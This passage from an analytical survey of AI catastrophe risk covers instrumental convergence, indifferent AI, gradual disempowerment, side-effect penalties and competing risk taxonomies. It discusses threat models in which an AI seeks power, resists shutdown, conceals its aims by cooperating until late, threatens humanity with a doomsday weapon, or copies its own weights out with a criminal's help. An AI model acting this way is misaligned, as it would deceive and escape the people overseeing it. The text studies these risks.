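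They apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If one keeps the game's rules but replaces its scoring with arbitrary rewards, most of those rewards still favour staying alive, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

The theorem covers optimal policies in a finite world, whereas in real tasks the agent usually lacks some information, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly removes this limitation by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions. But both results count rearrangements of a goal and don't measure which ones training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but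 say they don't yet understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

### Doubts about convergence

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that care so little about the consequences that they accept them. This is much more than a tendency to seek power. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it.

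He also shows that the counting can easily give a strange result. He replaces the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has seven states and the rest of the world has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 70% of the possible orders. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to contain them. But if a clever agent would see that all seven states are much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown is doubtful too.

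This objection seems right about the theorem, which establishes what would be best for most possible goals. A forecast also requires knowing how training selects among those goals. Thorstad's reasons for optimism about training are weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer shows that a chatbot can recognize the harm, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training to get results.

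Gallow approaches the question through decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown, and treats those desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but with three or more she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, close to the even split that no bias would produce.

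He also finds that Sia is biased toward keeping her present desires and toward acts that give her more choices later. The second bias agrees with the theorem about keeping options open. But he finds no general bias toward survival, better technology or more resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Sia may also care about the act itself, so a machine that values the act of calculating π might not stop to collect humanity's atoms.

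Gallow concludes that convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but his results are less comforting than that suggests. He proves that when Sia has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. If one of them is to exterminate humanity, that chance is enormous. The risk therefore depends heavily on which options a real system would have and how many of them are harmless.

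Companies also don't choose goals at random. They pay for systems that finish long and ambitious projects, and money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for such projects. Gallow notes that training an AI for a task may well make it want to do that task. This makes absurd goals less likely, but it could make AIs more likely to seek resources than his random sample suggests.

The danger also depends on whether the goal has a limit. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI will come into conflict with people, states and other AI systems if its goal is unbounded in space or time, or at least covers the whole Earth. A paperclip maximizer has an unbounded goal because it can always use more atoms, whereas the milk robot is finished once it delivers the milk.

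Philosophers disagree about goal preservation too. Gallow finds some bias toward it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, a rational AI could let people correct its goal, or let its goal drift away from a good one, without making a mistake by its own standards.

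### Would an indifferent AI kill people?

An AI would gain very little from people's atoms. Eight billion people with an average weight of 50 kg have a total mass of 4 × 10¹¹ kg, which is less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg. But an AI could kill people by using the rest of the planet, for instance by covering farmland with solar panels or heating the oceans with waste heat from its factories.

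The AI could also kill people to stop them interfering. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to regard its creators, national governments and rival AI teams as enemies, but suggest that it might use gentler methods on the rival teams, such as erasing their hard drives or phoning researchers late at night to disrupt their work. An AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity could probably also take away humanity's computer chips, and people would then no longer be much of a threat.

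Other writers argue that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI systems may well end up caring about people slightly, and that this could be enough. Suppose that, in the example with four goods, the AI gives air and quiet 1% of the weight it gives food and transport. If it values each good by the square root of its amount, each good's share of the resources is proportional to the square of its weight, so air and quiet together get about 0.01% of the total. That would be terrible in a world with 100 units of resources, but 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

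The calculation depends on diminishing returns. If each extra unit of a good were worth the same however much the AI already had, it would put all its resources into the goods with the highest weight, and people, with a weight of 1%, would get nothing.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied to the argument that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but he argued that an AI has no reason to leave us that light just because the share is small. A man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, the same share of his wealth, just because he would hardly miss it. He has to want to give it. The reply is correct about a strictly indifferent AI, but Christiano argues that such an AI may be unlikely, especially if it learned from human writing.

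Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the reply in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient way to satisfy a strange preference. An AI that slightly valued conversation, for example, might prefer to build something that talks more and eats less. For slight concern to be enough, it would therefore have to be for people as they are, and for their lives going as they would wish. Concern for something similar could produce the near misses described earlier, which may be worse than extinction.

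The case for trade relies on comparative advantage. Even if an AI does everything better than people, both can gain when each does what it is relatively best at. But comparative advantage only means that trading is better than not trading, and a powerful AI could also take what it wants. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who concluded from a formal model that rational agents will trade only while trade brings them more than force would.

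Suppose trade with the people on a piece of land earns the AI 5 units a year, while using the land itself would earn 50. If seizing the land uses up 450 units, the AI would recover them in ten years from the extra 45 a year. An AI that expected to exist for a century would seize it. As the AI became more powerful, seizing the land would take fewer units, and the AI would recover them sooner. Trade might protect people early on, while the AI still needed their power stations and factories, but it would protect them poorly after that.

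Extinction also requires more than a powerful AI with a reason to take resources. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why no group would survive. They treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people lose any real influence over the future but could survive and even prosper. The argument over slight concern is mostly about survival, but people whom such an AI spared would still have to live on whatever it left them.

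### Economies that stop needing people

People could lose their influence even if no single AI took over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. In this scenario, the indifference comes from the way the whole economy works, and no individual system needs a goal that excludes humans.

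Suppose a hectare of land can grow $2,000 worth of food a year or earn $20,000 a year as a site for machines that make more machines. As long as people earn good wages, they can outbid the machine owners for enough land to feed themselves. If AI drives their wages below the price of food, they no longer can. Each land sale would be legal and would look sensible to both the buyer and the seller.

Other writers had described parts of this process earlier. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who described a scenario in which competition pushes companies to automate and to prefer dealing with other automated companies, until the automated industries can sustain an economy without humans, and humanity dies. Turchin and Denkenberger include an "ascending non-human economy" in their table of risks, at a stage when AI is still narrow. On that view, many ordinary systems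 replacing people at once would be enough, even without a superintelligence.

People could protect themselves by owning the machines and living on the profits when wages disappeared. This would work only as long as governments respected their ownership, and a government that no longer needed workers or soldiers might find it easier to stop respecting it. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, since some of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that this isn't inevitable.

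Gradual scenarios also assume that technology keeps advancing while human institutions weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as a shared assumption. This assumption needs a defence because chip factories and power grids depend on courts, trade and political order. If institutions broke down early, AI development might slow before people had lost control, though the breakdown could itself be a catastrophe.

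### Giving people weight and limiting an AI's reach

The most direct remedy is to include people in the goal. The city could require the factory's AI to treat every household without water as a loss. This replaces indifference with the problems of failed friendliness, because someone now has to describe what people need, and whatever the description omits is still at risk. A fixed minimum is easier to get right than a full account of human welfare, but it protects only the things for which a minimum has been set.

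Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can work if people keep changing it. In their most successful arrangement, the AI must hold every unmentioned good constant, and people regularly choose which goods to mention. Suppose four goods start with 81, 9, 9 and 1 units, which gives a true value of 16, and people can name only two at a time. They first name the largest and smallest, and the AI divides those 82 units evenly, which raises the value to 18.8. Next they name one good that has 41 units and one that has 9, then the other two. All four end up with 25 units, and the value reaches its maximum of 20.

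This works because people can see how much of each good there is, and because the AI doesn't stop them from changing the objective. If instrumental convergence is even partly right, a capable AI might resist the change. The AI also has to be able to leave unmentioned goods alone, which is hard when nobody has listed them.

A side-effect penalty is meant to solve that last problem by discouraging large changes in general. In the square-root example, the first unit that the AI moves from air to food adds about 0.1 to its score. A penalty of 0.1 for every unit taken from air or quiet would stop it from taking any. With a penalty of 0.08, it would take about 14 of the 25 units from each, so a penalty that is only slightly too low loses much of its effect.

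To measure side effects without a list of goods, designers need a standard of comparison. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the world with how it would have been if the AI had never existed. Taken literally, this would mean that an AI that cured a dying patient could lower its penalty for side effects by killing her afterwards, because she would have died without the AI.

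Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops another approach, called attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking something irreplaceable would reduce that ability, and buying up a city's water would increase it, so the method penalizes both. Because it discourages gaining power, it is a fairly direct answer to instrumental convergence. However, researchers have mostly tested side-effect penalties in small simulated worlds, where it is much easier to work out what an action changes than in the real world.

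Designers can also give the AI a goal that it can finish, but the task needs a limit on effort as well as on output, such as a fixed budget and an end date. Bostrom has pointed out that an AI told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made them, so it might keep using resources to recount them.

The safest limits don't depend on the AI's goal. If the factory draws its water through a separate pipe too narrow to carry the district's supply, its AI can't take that supply no matter how much it would gain. Bank accounts, computing power and internet access can be limited in the same way. Like rules against neglect, these limits have to cover a company's competitors too.

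Limiting the resources of a single AI would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because each system could stay within its limits while people became unnecessary. The safeguards against this are political. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing work to machines need not disempower people if they keep real decision rights, have alternatives to the systems they use, and can still change the arrangement through their institutions. People can secure these safeguards most easily while the economy still needs their work, because they can threaten to withhold it.

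## Where the four causes overlap, and other ways to divide the scenarios

An investigator could classify the case of the factory AI that took a district's water as indifference or as unfriendliness through neglect. Both classifications are correct because they answer different questions. Anyone who treats the four causes as mutually exclusive has to discard a correct classification.

### Three questions behind four names

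Unfriendliness and failed friendliness depend on what the builders intended. A bug depends on whether the machine carried out its design, and indifference depends on what its goal contains. If each of these three factors can take two values, there are eight possible combinations (2 × 2 × 2) but only four names.

The smile maximizer fits two of the four causes. Its builders wanted happy people, so it is a case of failed friendliness. But the goal they gave it was about smiles rather than people, so it is also indifferent. Turchin and Denkenberger list it as a failure of benevolent AI, then add that it would ignore human existence and refer readers to their section on AI that ignores humanity. The paperclip maximizer, which they list as non-aligned, would treat people in much the same way. The two scenarios differ mainly in what the builders are said to have intended. Even that difference mostly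 disappears in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, where the builders were aiming at something else.

The overlap is only partial, because an AI that locks people up to keep them from injury has a flawed benign goal but is not indifferent to them. Bugs can overlap with indifference too. In the water system, the minimum flow was the only number that protected the residents, so the flipped bit that set it to 0 made the system indifferent to them.

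### An ordered set of questions

One repair is to treat indifference as a description that can accompany any cause. To find the cause itself, an investigator asks three questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes:

1. Did someone who built or altered the system mean it to do harm, or put it into use without seriously trying to make it safe? Then the cause is unfriendliness.
2. Did a hardware or software fault make the system depart from its design, and would it have been harmless otherwise? Then the cause is a bug.
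3. Did the builders mean the system to benefit people, but give it or train into it a goal that departs from what they meant? Then the cause is failed friendliness.

If every answer is no, the scheme doesn't cover the cause. Whatever the result, the investigator then asks separately whether the goal the system was pursuing gave people any weight. If it didn't, the system was indifferent.

Suppose the smile maximizer's builders meant well and tested it carefully, and no part of it fails. The third question then classifies it as failed friendliness, but it is also indifferent because it counts only smiles. The GPT-2 model that learned to write explicit text in 2019 is classified as a bug at the second question, since OpenAI's researchers wanted something harmless and a reorganisation of the code reversed two signs. That model wasn't indifferent, because its reward still depended on what people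 thought of the text, though in reverse. The factory's AI is classified as unfriendly at the first question if nobody considered the district's residents, and it is also indifferent.

The questions also work least well in the factory case. Suppose the company did hold a safety review, but it covered only the factory's own workers. One investigator might call that neglect. Another might call it a serious attempt, and then none of the questions would fit, because no part failed and the builders got exactly the goal they wanted. Removing indifference from the list of causes therefore leaves a small gap in the classification.

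The order of the questions matters because many accidents would get a yes to more than one. If a state builds a virus with some AI in it as a weapon, and a coding error lets it spread worldwide, the case counts as unfriendliness under the first question. That seems right, since correcting the error would only give the state a better weapon. Neglect is harder to classify. Somebody has nearly always been careless, so a strict reader could classify almost every accident as unfriendliness and never identify the fault that needs repair.

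Grey and Segerie (2025) avoid this problem in *The AI Risk Spectrum* by sorting risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treating corporate indifference as an "amplifier" that makes all of these more likely. This fits neglect well, because it harms nobody until a fault or a bad goal goes uncaught. The first question could likewise cover only people who want to cause harm, with neglect recorded separately, though this would narrow the meaning of unfriendliness.

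### Schemes based on when and how the danger arose

Yampolskiy classifies dangerous AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. His matrix combines two stages, before and after deployment, with four origins: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and independently, which mostly means through self-improvement. Some cases are exotic. An AI that astronomers extracted from an alien radio signal would fall under the environment before deployment, and an AI based on an upload of an unvetted person's brain would fall under mistakes.

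The matrix separates some cases that the four causes combine. A reversed sign in a system's goal is a bug whether a programmer or a cosmic ray caused it, but the matrix puts the first case under "by mistake" and the second under "environment". The distinction is useful because code review might catch the programmer's error, while error-correcting memory might catch the one caused by a cosmic ray.

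Dividing the scenarios by timing works less well. Yampolskiy lists bugs in the source code as a danger that arises before deployment and undetected bugs as one that arises after it, although programmers may have introduced both before release. He acknowledges that the two stages are hard to separate for an AI that keeps improving itself, and that most of the problems he lists could go in several cells.

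Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, used his matrix as the starting point for a database of risks collected from other people's lists. The database is maintained mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They revised the matrix over three rounds until it fit the risks they had found, and ended with separate labels for the entity that causes a risk, the intent and the timing. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of the risks (86%) had enough detail for the causal labels.

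| Label | Most common | Next | Other or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | AI, 42% | Human, 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment, 62% | Before deployment, 13% | 25% |

These shares describe what writers have listed, which may be very different from what is likely to happen. They also depend on Slattery and colleagues' unusual definition, which counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An AI that built factories expecting them to starve people would therefore cause intentional harm, even if it did not care whether anyone starved.

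### Schemes based on who is responsible

Turchin and Denkenberger's table has eight rows for the AI's level of power and ten columns for whose agency is at fault. They chose power because it roughly tracks time, and so shows how long people have to prepare. They chose agency because it shows whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society or the AI itself. Human error, human "terror" and people who "rationally" take risks for profit have separate columns, so the table distinguishes malice from neglect. Another column covers catastrophes that happen because no AI existed to prevent them. Most of the 80 cells are empty.

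Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, started from the fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to break an unwanted event down into the combinations of failures that could produce it. If the branches at each point cover every possibility, the ends of the branches cover every case. Their own tree branches on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. It ends in six types:

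- Diffusion of responsibility: no single institution is mainly responsible.
- "Bigger than expected": a system has far more influence than its creators foresaw.
- "Worse than expected": a system meant to have a large good effect has a bad one.
- Willful indifference: the creators don't care about the harm.
- Criminal weaponization.
- State weaponization.

Willful indifference describes a company's attitude rather than the content of a machine's goal, so it corresponds to neglect. In Critch and Russell's story about it, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by making them create problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, and one gets an outside group to audit the company. The auditors find no conclusive evidence because nobody can interpret the system, and the company carries on.

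In one story about a harm that is worse than expected, an assistant suggests replies to emails. It gets better feedback when it makes users nervous about offending each other, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another. The cause is ordinary failed friendliness, with feedback as the proxy.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these futures by whether the event resulted from an intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They also borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, so the event counts as intentional if someone means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies.

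In one of their stories, several states program drone fleets to strike back automatically when an opponent crosses certain lines. Each response crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. Under the rule, this counts as intentional killing by states, even though no government wanted it. That is fair as a judgement of blame, but someone looking for a remedy would probably care more about the automatic responses.

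Indifferent AI can fall on either side of their first question. The killing is unintentional if the AI covers farmland with solar panels and people starve, but intentional if it kills people to stop them interfering. Slattery and colleagues would call the starvation intentional too if the AI expected it. The same event can therefore get opposite labels under the two schemes, so comparing their totals for "intentional" harm would be a mistake.

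### Schemes based on what would prevent the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of safeguard that works against them. In misuse, a user tells the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its actions will do harm. In a structural risk, harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

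Their definition of misalignment is narrower than the usual one because it requires knowledge, although they define knowledge broadly enough to include a bias the AI learned as a kind of instinct. Neither this definition nor their definition of misuse covers a developer who wants to do harm, because that developer's AI and users aren't acting against its wishes. The omission is natural for a company planning its own safeguards, but it leaves out the case Yampolskiy considered most important.

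Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives up single categories and describes each risk on seven dimensions:

- whether someone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether it comes from humans, an AI or both
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether it follows a simple chain of events or involves feedback
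- whether it reaches people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence

Six of these have two values and one has three, which allows 192 different profiles (2⁶ × 3).

Chin lists remedies for most of the values, such as checking customers' identities for intentional harm and mapping how agents interact for harm from several agents. Other remedies, such as "create trustworthy AI" for harm that results from failure, are too general to help much. Chin also classes the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confined to those directly involved, which is doubtful because a pathogen can infect strangers.

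The table matches the main schemes to the four causes. The matches are approximate because most of the schemes divide the scenarios differently.

| Scheme | Unfriendliness | Failed friendliness | Bug | Indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose; neglect is a mistake | By mistake | By mistake or environment | By mistake or independently |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human terror; "rational" risk-taking; AI aligned with malevolent humans | Wrongly aligned AI | Human error; AI's errors and bugs | Non-aligned AI |
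| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference; both kinds of weaponization | Worse than expected | Bigger or worse than expected | No type of its own |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intent of states, institutions or individuals; neglect is unintentional | Unintentional, or the AI's intent | Unintentional, or the AI's intent | Unintentional, or the AI's intent |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, if a user is to blame | Misalignment | Mostly mistakes | Misalignment |
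| Slattery and colleagues | Human and intentional | Human and unintentional, or AI and intentional | Mostly unintentional | AI and intentional, if the AI expects the harm |

No other scheme has a category that exactly matches indifference, and only Turchin and Denkenberger's column for non-aligned AI comes close. This is some support for treating indifference as a description rather than a separate cause.

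### Covering every case, once

A complete scheme is easy to make, but Critch and Russell think a scheme is useful only if it uncovers new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that one could sort every disaster by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would be exhaustive but worthless.

Critch and Russell still object to schemes that leave scenarios out, and they criticise Yampolskiy's matrix for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. If several companies build systems for different purposes and these do harm together, there may be no shared intention to classify. The four causes rely on the same assumption about "the builders". Critch and Russell avoid gaps in their own scheme by including a type for diffuse responsibility, which covers whatever the other five types miss.

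Any rule that makes the categories exclusive loses some information. Critch and Tsimerman put every scenario in the first category that fits, as the ordered questions above do. If a state starts a war and an AI with its own goal of killing finishes it, this rule classifies the event under states and omits the AI's part. Slattery and colleagues allow each risk only one value per label and use "Other" for risks that fit both main values. This represents mixed cases more accurately, but it leaves a fifth to a third of the risks without a definite value on each label.

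Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and don't cover every scenario. They describe a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, and they would apply the main safeguards against misuse and misalignment together. This approach is better for choosing safeguards, because a company that gives a scenario a single label might stop after dealing with one cause.

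A single label could even make things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that some possible techniques wouldn't. A company that classified its problem only as misalignment might never check whether its alignment techniques increased the risk of misuse.

### Whether different people give the same answer

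If two investigators put the same accident under different causes, they may recommend different repairs. Researchers measure such agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. If the coders agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

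People can agree closely when they sort incidents into narrow technical categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 service incidents by whether the cause was in the infrastructure, the model's configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. When engineers labelled 31 of the incidents again, agreement was high (κ = 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). They used a written rulebook that they had revised after a trial round, and they didn't have to decide what anyone had intended.

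Broader schemes tend to leave more room for disagreement. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents by having three of its authors tag five incidents. The average overlap was 0.71, about what two coders would get if they shared five of the seven tags they used between them. The authors call this good agreement, but five incidents is a tiny sample, and people who write a taxonomy probably agree about it more than outsiders would. When ChatGPT tagged the incidents, its overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55.

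The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has had similar trouble. One scheme for labeling its incidents was meant to reduce variation between annotators, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that this variation remained a challenge. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) accepts that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. It is also unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

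*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) is more directly relevant to sorting by cause. Expert annotators looked for the technical causes of 41 incidents from the database and found an average of 3.78 per incident. They marked about half of their annotations as "potential" because the reports didn't contain enough information to be sure. These results count somewhat against Turchin and Denkenberger's view that most accidents have one main contributor, but they don't refute it, since one of an incident's several causes can still matter much more than the rest. Someone who has only public reports will often have to guess which one.

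Slattery and colleagues had a single reviewer code each risk, and say they haven't tested whether independent users would agree. Nobody appears to have tested this for the four causes either. Users would probably agree most often about whether a failure was a bug, because engineers can compare a program with its specification, and least often about whether the builders seriously tried to make the system safe.

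### What the four causes leave out

A system with the right goal and no fault can still do harm because it is wrong about the world. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout. The builders meant well, and calling the error a bug would stretch the term, because no part of the system departed from its design. The AI that kills people to send them to an afterlife is a more extreme case of this.

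Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They recommend more capable AI, automatic checks on its actions, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. Their expectation seems reasonable as long as developers keep AI out of those situations, which may be hard if their competitors don't.

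A good system can also become harmful when many people use it. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that gives advice about stress and does well in a six-month trial. Later, more than half of people in their twenties use it. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs together. The advice may have suited each person in the trial, but giving it to so many people at once caused harm. This could be called failed friendliness, though a careful reading of the chatbot's goal might find nothing wrong.

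The largest omission from the four causes is harm that no single party causes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The crash did not require malicious intent or a faulty program. People later reversed the damage.

The water system can fail in this way too. Suppose ten cities share a river that supplies 100 units a day, and each city needs 9, so there is enough for everyone. But each city's AI takes 12 units so that its residents will have a reserve, and the total of 120 runs the river dry. Even if one city shut off its pumps completely, the other nine would still take 108. Each AI is doing what its own city wanted, so the answer to all three ordered questions is no. The cities need an agreement about shares, or an authority that can enforce one.

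It is fair to call this ten cases of failed friendliness, because each city's goal left out the other cities. But an engineer could not fix the problem by correcting one city's goal, since that would only leave that city with less water.

Arms races have the same structure. Turchin and Denkenberger compare them to the overuse of a shared resource, in which every party acts rationally and none can do better by changing course alone. If cheap drones became weapons of mass destruction, for example, each state might build swarms because its rivals were doing so, and the race could end in an accidental war. The drones are weapons, so the war would fall under unfriendliness by the first question, but stopping one state's program wouldn't stop the race.

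Even systems with good goals could fight each other. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about every living thing on Earth. People would probably be fine under either, but the first could look purely evil to the second. An AI that respected people's moral choices might also clash with one trying to build a paradise for everyone. They cite the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation as a precedent. One proposed solution is for such systems to show each other their source code and agree on a combined goal, though a system could present false code.

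An AI's good goal can also give a rival a reason to endanger people. If one AI values human life and its opponent doesn't, the opponent can threaten to release a lethal virus unless the first gives way. The threat works only because the first AI values human life, so making that AI friendlier would not remove the danger and might give the opponent more leverage.

Few schemes pay much attention to such cases. Yampolskiy mentions in a single sentence that a group of safe AIs may be dangerous together, and Slattery and colleagues found risks from several interacting agents in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. A fifth, structural cause would fill the gap and also cover gradual disempowerment. But it would be less helpful for choosing remedies than the other four, because structural risks often each need their own solution, as Shah and colleagues note. Investigators would mainly use it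 as a warning that repairing one system won't be enough.

### Why early behaviour hides the cause

All these schemes are easiest to apply after a catastrophe, when people can ask what went wrong. Preventing one requires recognising the cause beforehand, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect AIs with very different goals to behave almost alike at first.

The claim concerns "young AI", which has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. Such an AI would need to act quickly, because its owners might switch it off and rival systems might overtake it. It would therefore focus on survival and power, whatever its final goals. It might also hide its intentions by cooperating with its owners until very late. A benevolent AI might choose a gentler route, but only if this didn't endanger its success.

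Turchin and Denkenberger go further and suggest that a benevolent AI might threaten humanity with a doomsday weapon in order to win. If it expected the threat to bring victory in 1% of cases and to have to use the weapon in the other 99%, the threat would have a positive expected value only if victory were worth more than 99 times the loss from human extinction. An AI that expected to fill the galaxy with happy people might think it was. Anyone watching would reasonably conclude from the threat that the AI was hostile.

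A benevolent AI and a smile maximizer can behave so similarly that even alarming behavior barely helps an observer tell them apart. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be either one. A young smile maximizer has a 90% chance of secretly acquiring more computing power, and a benevolent AI has an 80% chance. If the observer catches the AI doing this, the probability that it is a smile maximizer rises only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

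The claim depends on instrumental convergence, so Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts about convergence apply here too. If an AI's final goal affects its early choices more than Turchin and Denkenberger expect, those choices will reveal more about that goal. For example, a system with a limited task might not seek extra computing power, and an observer could then tell it apart from the others.

Besides the system's behaviour, investigators can use messages and contracts, which may show whether the builders wanted harm, and engineers can look for bugs by comparing the running system with its design. The content of a learned goal is much harder to check. To do that, investigators rely heavily on the system's behaviour, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect to be least informative early on.

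## Which causes experiments, incidents and expert surveys point to

A single failure rarely shows whether an AI system has the wrong goal or just slipped up. Repeating the task can help, because a system with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while slips should vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to ask whether very capable systems are likely to fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by acting erratically, in ways that serve no goal.

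In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, arguing that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he considered harms like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than a misaligned singleton.

An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would come under failed friendliness or indifference. Erratic failure is harder to classify. Language models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary widely even when the software works as designed, though from outside this looks like a bug.

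### Bias and variance

Suppose the water system should open a valve to 50%, and its operators make the same request many times. If it always opens the valve to 60%, the squared error is 100 each time, and all of it comes from bias, because the average setting is wrong. If it opens the valve to 40% half the time and to 60% the other half, the squared error is still 100 each time. But now the average is right, and all the error comes from variance. In general:

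Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

The first valve has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has one of 1. Error-incoherence describes the kind of error a system makes, not the amount.

Researchers usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they took three samples with each of 10 different sets of example questions in the prompt.

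In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, which checks code with automatic tests. Other questions concerned safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface.

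### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that, across all the tasks and leading models, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer answers, although accuracy was about the same. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

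Telling a model to reason for longer had a different effect from the model doing so unprompted. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If an error of 1 consists of 0.4 squared bias and 0.6 variance, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.15, and error-incoherence falls from 60% to 27%. Averaging works for exam questions but not for many real-world actions, such as shutting a water main, because the first attempt already takes effect.

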